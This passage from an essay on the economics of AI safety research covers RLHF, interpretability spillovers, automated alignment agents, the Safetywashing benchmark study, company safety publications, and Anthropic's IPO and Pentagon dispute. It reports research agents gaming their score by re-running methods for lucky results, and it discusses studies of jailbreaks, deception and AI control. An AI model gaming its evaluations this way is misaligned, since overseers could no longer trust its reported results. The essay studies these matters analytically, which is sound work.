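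Christiano conceded that much of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with models of GPT-3's size and seemed to need larger ones, so safety researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. This lowers *b* for the early years. There is fairly good evidence for his claim that RLHF would have been developed anyway, but much weaker evidence that it was worth developing sooner.

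### Interpretability and a rival to the transformer

Interpretability research has also helped people build new models. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with the words before it. The computation needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. State space models instead keep a running summary of the text, so the computation grows much more slowly, but as of 2022 they were still worse at language.

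In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used interpretability research to look for the reason. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. They argued that this ability explains most of a transformer's skill at learning from examples in its prompt. Fu and colleagues designed a test of this ability in which a model reads 30 symbols, including a special marker. When the marker appears again at the end, the model must recall the symbol that followed it the first time.

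A small transformer got every answer right, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. Guessing would score 5%. Fu and colleagues inferred that the state space models could not reliably remember what followed a particular event or compare symbols across a sequence. They designed a new component, H3, to do both, and it scored 100%.

The improvement carried over to real text. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

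| Model | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Two earlier state space models | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

A larger version of the last design generated text 2.4 times faster than a transformer. This is the kind of capability spillover that worried Blomquist and colleagues. It was also a knowledge spillover, because Anthropic had published its findings. Unlike OpenAI with RLHF, Anthropic did not get a product to sell from its research.

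It is less certain how much the interpretability research contributed. Fu and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the values that belong to particular keys, a test they took from older work with a different origin. When they added two attention layers to the earlier state space model that had scored 6.8%, its perplexity was 19.8, almost as good as that of the best H3 design. The diagnosis clearly helped them build a better state space model, but most of the advantage over transformers may have come from combining the two architectures.

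### Capability in the service of safety

More capable models can also make safety work cheaper. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that frontier models were already helping to develop their successors and asked whether they could speed up alignment research as well. Anthropic built AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to study how a strong model can learn from a weaker one's supervision. It reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

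In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

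The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of truthful answers from 40% to 70% closes half the gap. The agents improved the score on all ten failures. The improvements held on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

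The contest wasn't fair, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as fair. The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from one attempt to the next. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance.

The alignment tax also reappeared. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten out of ten is hard to dismiss as chance, even allowing for some of the tests using the same model.

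Another experiment came closer to how a developer might use the technique. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

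If these results hold up, developers will be able to fix known failures with much less effort. However, the agents need a score to optimize, and the failures that matter most may not have one. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures will appear only during days of autonomous work. Each test would then be slow, and alignment would improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by re-running the same method to try for a lucky score.

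The system searches for training methods that raise a benchmark score, so someone could also use it to improve a model's programming by replacing the deception benchmark with a programming one. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) covered the paper as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems.

### Deciding what to publish

A laboratory that keeps such a result secret limits the knowledge spillover, but it also denies its rivals a way to make their models safer. If OpenAI had kept RLHF to itself, the technique might have given the company a longer lead without making anyone else's chatbot more reliable.

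The laboratories in these cases chose to publish. OpenAI described how it trained InstructGPT in enough detail for others to copy. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton released the code for the agent in *A3*, which finds and corrects safety failures with little human help. Their project came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme as the work by Chen and colleagues, who published their agents' instructions along with their results. Published work is a biased sample, because it leaves out whatever laboratories decided to keep private.

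Safety researchers have suggested rules of thumb for choosing projects, which can also help with decisions about publication. Christiano's rule is that RLHF research needs an argument that it will help address an important failure, and that calling it alignment is not enough. Another rule is to skip problems that companies must solve anyway to sell their products and work on those that will remain. This second rule would have excluded RLHF, but it would allow research on how a model might learn to deceive its raters.

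Automated alignment research is harder to classify. A laboratory could publish the ten fixes, which mostly improve safety, and withhold the system that found them. But that system is largely a procedure for organising a commercial model's work, and TechCrunch reports that training AI with AI has become a very popular goal among new laboratories. Secrecy would probably delay those laboratories only briefly, and it would prevent other safety researchers from checking the results and using the method.

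## Measuring how far safety and capability overlap

The argument about RLHF relied on guesses about how much one technique had sped up the field. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, studied something they could measure. They asked whether the benchmarks that researchers use to track safety measure anything besides general capability. If a safety score rises whenever models get more capable, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

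They wanted researchers to aim for differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise a model's safety more than its other abilities. In the example of the five developers, such work would have a public benefit γ well above its spillover harm σ.

### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues collected the results of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models not yet trained as assistants) on 12 standard tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and commonsense reasoning. A score of 60% may be excellent on one test and poor on another, so they first rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models.

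They then combined the 12 rescaled scores, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>12</sub>, into a weighted sum:

*capability score = w<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>12</sub>z<sub>12</sub>*

Principal component analysis, a standard method, weights the test scores so that the models' combined scores spread out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, so the combined score accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

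### Comparing two rankings

The next step was to rank the same models on a safety benchmark and see how well the two rankings agreed, much as Olson and Zeckhauser did with NATO members' economies and defence budgets. If *d* is the number of places by which a model's two ranks differ, and there are *n* models, Spearman's rank correlation is

*ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))*

Suppose five models, from most to least capable, are A, B, C, D and E, and a safety benchmark ranks them A, C, B, D, E. Models B and C each differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of *d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the benchmark had reversed the order, the correlation would be −1.

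Now suppose the safety order is B, C, D, E, A. Model A is four places out and the others are one place out each, so the squared differences add up to 20 and the correlation is 0. The most capable model is the least safe of the five, but someone who saw only the correlation might conclude that safety has nothing to do with capability.

Ren and colleagues found that their capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with the capability score is therefore about as close to the capability tests as they are to each other. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. They also scored every benchmark so that a higher number means a safer model, which makes a negative correlation bad news. These are the main results for chat models:

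| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 0.89 |
| | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 |
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Older tests with misleading text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.82, 0.66, 0.46 |
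| Bias | Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ Ambiguous | 0.33, 0.29, −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

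Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

Ethics benchmarks appear near both ends of the table. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise ordinary moral considerations, which is a kind of knowledge, while the sycophancy test measures what the model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the gap, but warn against relying on it without measurement. A model scores lower on WMDP the more it knows about weapons, so a strong negative correlation with capability is close to inevitable.

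### Two measures of calibration

A benchmark can follow capability because of the way it keeps score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure is the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a model that is right a share *p* of the time and always states a confidence of *c*, it comes to

*(p − c)² + p(1 − p)*

Only the first term concerns calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always assigns its answers 100% confidence. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse. Among the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while calibration error, which leaves out the second term, had a correlation of 0.20.

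The same example shows why a correlation across models doesn't measure the effect of a particular safety project. Suppose researchers train the overconfident model to output 90% confidence instead of 100%. Its Brier score improves from 0.10 to 0.09 without the model becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing techniques on one model. But they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a metric becomes popular, and they cite research on corrupted images, where later papers stopped using metrics that controlled for capability.

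### By-products of scale

A high correlation may mean that a safety property is a joint product, which the developer supplies in the course of making a better model. A company that trains a larger model because customers want one may get more truthful answers from it without extra effort. Those answers are just as valuable to the people who rely on them, but a grant to produce them would be poorly spent if the company would produce them anyway.

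Developers' wealth may also explain some of the correlations. Rich developers can afford both more computing and more careful safety training, so their models might lead both rankings even if neither kind of spending affects the other. Safety and capability can also trade off within each model even if they are correlated across models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy, a form of alignment tax.

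Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences. If five models, from least to most capable, score 60.1, 60.2, 60.3, 60.4 and 60.5 on a safety test, the correlation is 1, even though the most capable model scores only 0.4 points higher than the least capable. A training method that added 10 points would stand out. A *Safetywashing* co-author largely conceded this in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the paper, and agreed that such a benchmark would be less open to abuse.

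Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

### Results from newer models

The study's chat models were mostly small by later standards and varied greatly in ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They measured capability with two knowledge tests. One was GPQA, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a benchmark for safety research and concluded was a measure of capability.

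Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample to about 40 models, the last two figures moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain the changes. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance, using other attacks and older models. Neither study found a strong positive correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance, so there is little evidence here that greater capability prevents misuse on its own.

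Correlations from small samples of models can be badly misleading. With nine models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between general knowledge and a model's ability to recognise harmless behaviour as harmless, but with 20 models it was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* are a better sample than seven, but many of them belong to the same few families, so its smaller correlations deserve some caution.

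Some safety tests did agree with each other after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. Models that refused or failed to carry out harmful tasks on a benchmark called AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 (plausible range 0.17 to 0.97). Some agreement was to be expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but the result still suggests that safety work can improve something here other than general ability. One weakness of AgentHarm is that it counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, and the model that ranked first on it, Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the weakest of 18 models at science questions.

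Among models of similar capability, safety also varied by developer. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining differences in one test and more than half in the other. Wang and colleagues say that none of these findings is causal, and they had only a few models from each company. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety simply comes with scale.

Other recent work suggests the same. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability rank models consistently, while tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often do not. It does not attribute this inconsistency to poorly built tests, since a concept like bias may have many dimensions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, cites several reports that more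 capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own, but it does not verify those reports.

A company can use safety scores for safetywashing only if it publishes them. Ren and colleagues give one example, in which Google DeepMind reported results on a bias benchmark that has a correlation of 0.77 with capability, though the benchmark's creators had intended it only as a comparison for a harder test. But Stanford HAI finds that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. Ren and colleagues also describe two forms of safetywashing that need no published score. Work from a well-known safety team may count as safety research because of who wrote it, and researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

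### Funding what scale won't fix

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* advises researchers to "focus on safety problems that aren't solved with scale." Its title refers to the observation that, over the history of AI, methods that can use more computing power have tended to beat methods tuned to a fixed amount. Ren and colleagues reason that models will keep growing, so any safety property that improves with size will improve whether or not anyone works on it. They therefore want safety researchers to look for flaws that will remain or get worse in later generations, and to report how each new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

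This is a measurable version of the rule of thumb that safety researchers should skip problems companies must solve to sell their products. It also doesn't assume that capability is harmless. Ren and colleagues stress that a model can become more truthful while also becoming more useful to someone building a weapon, so overall risk may rise even as several safety scores improve.

Defenders of alignment research reply that a model's skills may carry over to unfamiliar situations better than the training that keeps its goals on track. *Safetywashing* lists this among its "dubious intuitive arguments". Such a model would be very good at pursuing the wrong thing, and testing which chatbot answers people prefer would not reveal this beforehand. Research on supervising very capable systems faces a similar difficulty, because it aims to handle answers that people can no longer check.

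Ren and colleagues respond that if such failures persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. That seems right, but it helps defenders of alignment research as much as critics, because it means the study has shown a fault in the benchmarks. The research may still address a real problem that nobody has learned to measure. The paper's conclusion that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research goes well beyond what correlations can show.

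A more practical problem with the advice is that a property can fail to improve with scale and still benefit the developer. Jailbreaks embarrass companies, so companies work on preventing them even though larger models are not reliably better at resisting them. A funder looking for work that nobody else will pay for needs to know which properties companies have reason to work on, as well as which will improve with scale.

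### What companies published, 2022–2024

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) gathered safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024 either on the companies' websites or as preprints whose first author worked at one of them. They kept the 80 papers relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse and put each in the category that fitted it best. They also considered whether work in each category would help a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

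| Topic | Papers | Commercial incentive, as Delaney and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | More helpful and less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Recruitment, future rules on explaining decisions, ideas for better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, access to high-stakes markets |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and customers |
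| Power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since limits on it could make systems less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable products |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods that are easier to prove safe) | 2 | Very weak, since any payoff is distant |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Privacy law, some protection of reputation |
| Model organisms (simple models built to show a flaw such as deception) | 1 | Weak or negative |
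| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control (preventing harm by a model that may be misaligned) | 0 | Ability to deploy models that the company does not fully trust |

The four largest topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Ren and colleagues found some of the strongest overlap with capability in the largest topic, human feedback, which fits the joint-products account.

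Companies' incentives only partly match what they publish. Honesty research would be valuable to companies, but they published only three papers on it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies might keep such work private because it also makes systems more capable. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, which may reflect its history and values more than any general incentive. The researchers also judged the incentives themselves, without figures to support their judgments.

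Model organisms are unusual because their private return may be negative. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it could alarm the public and encourage regulation. If the company's products later cause harm, the research could help show that it knew of the danger and was negligent. In the notation used earlier, β would be negative, and the company might avoid the work even if it cost nothing.

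Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, safety by design and the safety of interacting systems to remain neglected without outside money. Their count understates some of this work. DeepMind, for example, had published tests of how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed those papers because of their titles or first authors. Research on robustness may be especially likely to stay secret, since publishing a defence can help attackers bypass it.

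### Newer counts

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, has a narrower list. It leaves out capability-focused research and work on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. From 2023 to the end of May 2026, the list includes 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The nine companies' total was 40 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 24 in the first five months of 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's output rose from 11 papers to 20, while OpenAI's fell from 12 to nine.

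Three companies produce most of this public research, and four of their competitors appear to be free riding on it, judging by their publications. A paper count does not measure how much a company spends or how good its work is.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a much broader definition that includes everyday reliability. It counts 255 safety and reliability papers from AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025, or 20% of their papers on generative AI, compared with 14% for universities. Company research was again concentrated in alignment and testing. Little of it covered the risks that appear after a model's release or the safety of AI agents, which companies were already selling.

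The forecast about neglected topics has only partly held up. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all mentor outside researchers on model organisms and on control. The institute's list of topics includes neither safety by design nor the safety of interacting systems. Agent foundations, a branch of safety by design that studies agency theoretically, fell from 17.6% of safety papers across the field in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026). Weak commercial incentives can't be the only reason for this decline, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit that had championed the research, had lost hope of getting significant results in time.

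Companies also pay for some outside research, which could cover topics their own staff neglect. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year and a $7.5 million contribution from OpenAI to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic runs a paid fellowship and gives researchers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000. The Future of Life Institute found no dedicated grants for outside safety research at the other six companies.

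## Anthropic and the market for trustworthy models

Researchers who sorted companies' safety papers by commercial incentive had to judge for themselves which topics would be profitable. Sales figures are now available for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has built its reputation on safety, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Earlier that year, it refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude without restrictions, and the department responded by barring it as a supplier. The accounts and the dispute both offer some evidence of how much customers will pay for safety, though neither is a clean test.

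### What buyers would have to know

Askell and colleagues write that if markets worked well and everyone knew how much harm a product was likely to do, companies could be expected to invest as much in safety as would be best for society. A simple example shows what happens when buyers lack that information or the harm falls on strangers.

Suppose that making a model safer costs $5 per customer and saves each customer $8 in accidents. Customers who can see the difference will pay more for the safer version. If customers can't see it, they will pay the same for either version, and a developer that spends the $5 loses it. Now suppose the safer version also prevents $50 of harm to strangers. It is then far more valuable to society, but a self-interested customer won't pay any more for it.

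Askell and colleagues also list what developers may spend or give up for safety. A careful developer pays for data, testing and research into social effects. It may accept worse performance, for example by limiting a self-driving car's speed, or turn down a profitable project, such as some kinds of facial recognition. It may also lose the advantages of being first, which include loyal users and first pick of scarce staff. Askell and colleagues are unsure how large this last loss is, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and often do better. They say their paper analyzes more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first is at least moderately valuable.

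### A provider and its clients

Many buyers of AI models are themselves businesses, and an accident costs them money. The model by Tsoy, in which several travel agencies buy access to one provider's language model, describes this kind of market. Its events happen in four steps:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
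3. Each agency chooses how much further safety training to do for itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per booking is still

*c = a + b / n^θ*

with θ in place of β, which now stands for a developer's private benefit. Suppose that *a*, the cost with perfect training, is $30, the accident penalty *b* is $20 and θ is 0.5. If *n* counts safety data in thousands of examples, then 1,000 examples give a cost of $50, 4,000 give $40 and 16,000 give $35. Each further saving takes much more data than the last.

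An agency's own data is more relevant to its work, so Tsoy counts it in full and discounts the provider's. But the provider's training benefits every agency, while an agency's training benefits only that agency.

Competition gives the agencies a strong reason to invest. With two agencies, the first one's sales per customer in the market are

*q₁ = (2 − s − 2c₁ + s·c₂) / (4 − s²)*

where *s* measures how similar the agencies' services are, from 0 to 1, and costs are fractions of the most that anyone would pay for a first booking. Its profit is proportional to *q₁*². Lower costs let an agency cut its price and sell more, and some of those extra sales come from its rival.

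For example, take *s* = 0.8, a maximum price of $100 and 10,000 customers. Each agency can spend $20,000 on safety data to reduce its cost per booking from $50 to $40. Leaving out the provider's fee, their profits are:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | $31,900 | $31,900 |
| Only A invests | $36,700 | $24,000 |
| Both invest | $25,900 | $25,900 |

Each agency does better by investing, whatever the other does, so both invest and end up about $6,000 worse off than if neither had. This is why Tsoy finds that client firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The public can still benefit. In this example, the price of a booking falls from about $68 to $61, and travellers gain more than twice as much as the agencies lose.

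The provider has the opposite problem, because it pays the full cost of its safety training but shares the gains with the agencies. Suppose better training would cost the provider $60,000 and raise the agencies' combined profits by $100,000 before fees. If the provider can capture half of that gain in fees, it receives only $50,000, so it does not do the training, even though the industry as a whole would gain $40,000. Tsoy considers a version in which the provider is liable for accidents and finds a similar result.

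In this model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, whether it applies to the provider or the agencies. A strict minimum also cuts their profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, so none of this applies to them. An agency that would pay well to avoid an embarrassing chatbot may pay nothing for a safeguard against biological weapons. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful. Every client in the model therefore wants more safety if the price is low enough, but Anthropic had a client that wanted less.

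### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the board, while the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder business.

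The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from about 950. Customers from the year before were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

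Anthropic presents safety to investors partly as a source of risk. It warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. It also disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such delays are expensive because Anthropic has large fixed bills. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, or almost $6 billion a month. Anthropic must make many of these payments even if it doesn't use the capacity.

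The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Thezvi read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow the general pace of development only if its whole industry does. But on the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to bend to "business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

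A company has to warn investors in its prospectus about anything that might lose them money, which encourages it to list the costs of safety in detail. A chief executive speaking to the public has more reason to stress his principles. Anthropic's response when a large customer objected to its restrictions is better evidence than either statement.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In July 2025 the department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, according to the policy analysts Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The dispute arose when Anthropic and the department negotiated over how the military could use Claude.

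The department wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic said it had asked for two exceptions. It considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, where they would endanger soldiers and civilians, and it objected to mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of their rights. The second exception protects people other than Anthropic and its customer, much like the safeguards on facial recognition that Askell and colleagues thought the market would undersupply.

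According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, the department threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude or to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The department would be treating Claude as a vital product in the first case and a dangerous one in the second.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Hegseth made it formal on 3 March under two laws. The government normally reserves this designation for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

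Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in one of the cases. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she accepted that the department could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from somebody else, but ruled that it could not use other powers to punish the company for refusing its demands and criticising it in public.

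On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. It held that the law did not require Anthropic to have meant any harm, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

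*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the judges also relied on Anthropic's continuing ability to influence the model through training and updates. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals that the government complained about. In October the company asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026).

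The two sides still describe the disagreement differently. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview from 20 November in which Emil Michael, the department's head of research, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those categories are much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic says it requested.

A model that refuses dangerous requests is less likely to embarrass most businesses, but for an army a refusal can itself be a safety failure. Customers therefore value different qualities in a "trustworthy" model, and a developer that adds a restriction may gain one buyer's trust and lose another's.

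### What the refusal cost

The $200 million contract itself was small for Anthropic, which makes that much in sales in a little over a day at its third-quarter rate.

The designation affected more than the contract, because other companies that work for the military could breach their own contracts by using Claude. Some have become cautious about using it at all. By May, eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, had agreements to provide AI for the department's classified systems. In June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The move was gradual, and the department used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

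The Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Because the government can restrict Anthropic's sales in this way, the value of any contract doesn't measure the full harm its hostility could do to the company.

Harris and Cho report a surge in Claude's popularity with the public. Some people may have wanted to reward a company for standing by its limits. Others may just have heard of Claude for the first time through publicity about the company's fight with the president. If people were rewarding the refusal, other developers have a reason to copy it, but if they were responding to the publicity, a different kind of controversy might have had the same effect.

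Customers who switched because of the dispute may also have paid no more for Claude than for its rival. Their revenue would still be a private benefit to Anthropic, but their choice sets only a lower limit of about zero on what they would pay for its principles. The department's choice is easier to interpret. It already knew and used Claude and objected to the conditions of use, so the restrictions had a negative value to it.

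The public benefit of the refusal depends on what the companies that replaced Anthropic allow. If they allow everything it refused, surveillance and autonomous weapons may go ahead with different software, and Anthropic's sacrifice will have protected few people. If they hold to similar limits, or if its example makes it easier for them to do so, the benefit is larger. The lawsuits could also benefit the public, because a final ruling that the government may not punish a supplier for its safety terms would protect every AI company, including those that paid nothing towards the case.

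### Why growth does not show that safety sells

Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, more than doubling in the quarter after the formal designation. Several explanations fit these figures at least as well as the idea that customers were rewarding the company's stand.

Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers. Companies that find a good coding tool will use it more as it improves, whatever they think of its maker's views on surveillance.

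The third quarter also fits this explanation. Growth slowed to 47%, which thezvi blamed on Anthropic's weaker models. Users had disliked several recent versions of Claude, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention. Anthropic was no less committed to its restrictions than before, so if safety were the main attraction, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. However, this is one commentator's diagnosis of one quarter, and 47% in three months is still fast growth.

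The ninefold rise in existing customers' spending also doesn't show how much they pay for safety. Suppose a customer spent $100 last year and would have spent $90 if Claude had been equally capable but less safe. This year it spends $900. Safety may account for $90 of that, if its value has grown with use, or for the same $10 as before. The accounts would show only the $900 total, because the customer pays one price for capability and safety together.

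Safety arguably matters more than this suggests. A bank may refuse to give any model access to its records until it is satisfied that the model will not leak them. It might pay no more for a model that far exceeds its safety standard than for one that just meets it, but it would not buy one that falls short. All of Anthropic's sales to the bank would then depend on safety, even though safety earned no visible premium. As AI systems take on more sensitive work, customers may also raise their minimum standard, which would make safety and capability complements.

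Under such a threshold, a developer gains nothing from exceeding the customer's standard. Once all the leading developers meet it, customers will choose between them on other grounds. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, thinks safety will most likely remain a constraint on Anthropic's ability to compete. He also points out that similar safety frameworks at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic inspired them, since all these companies face the same regulatory pressure.

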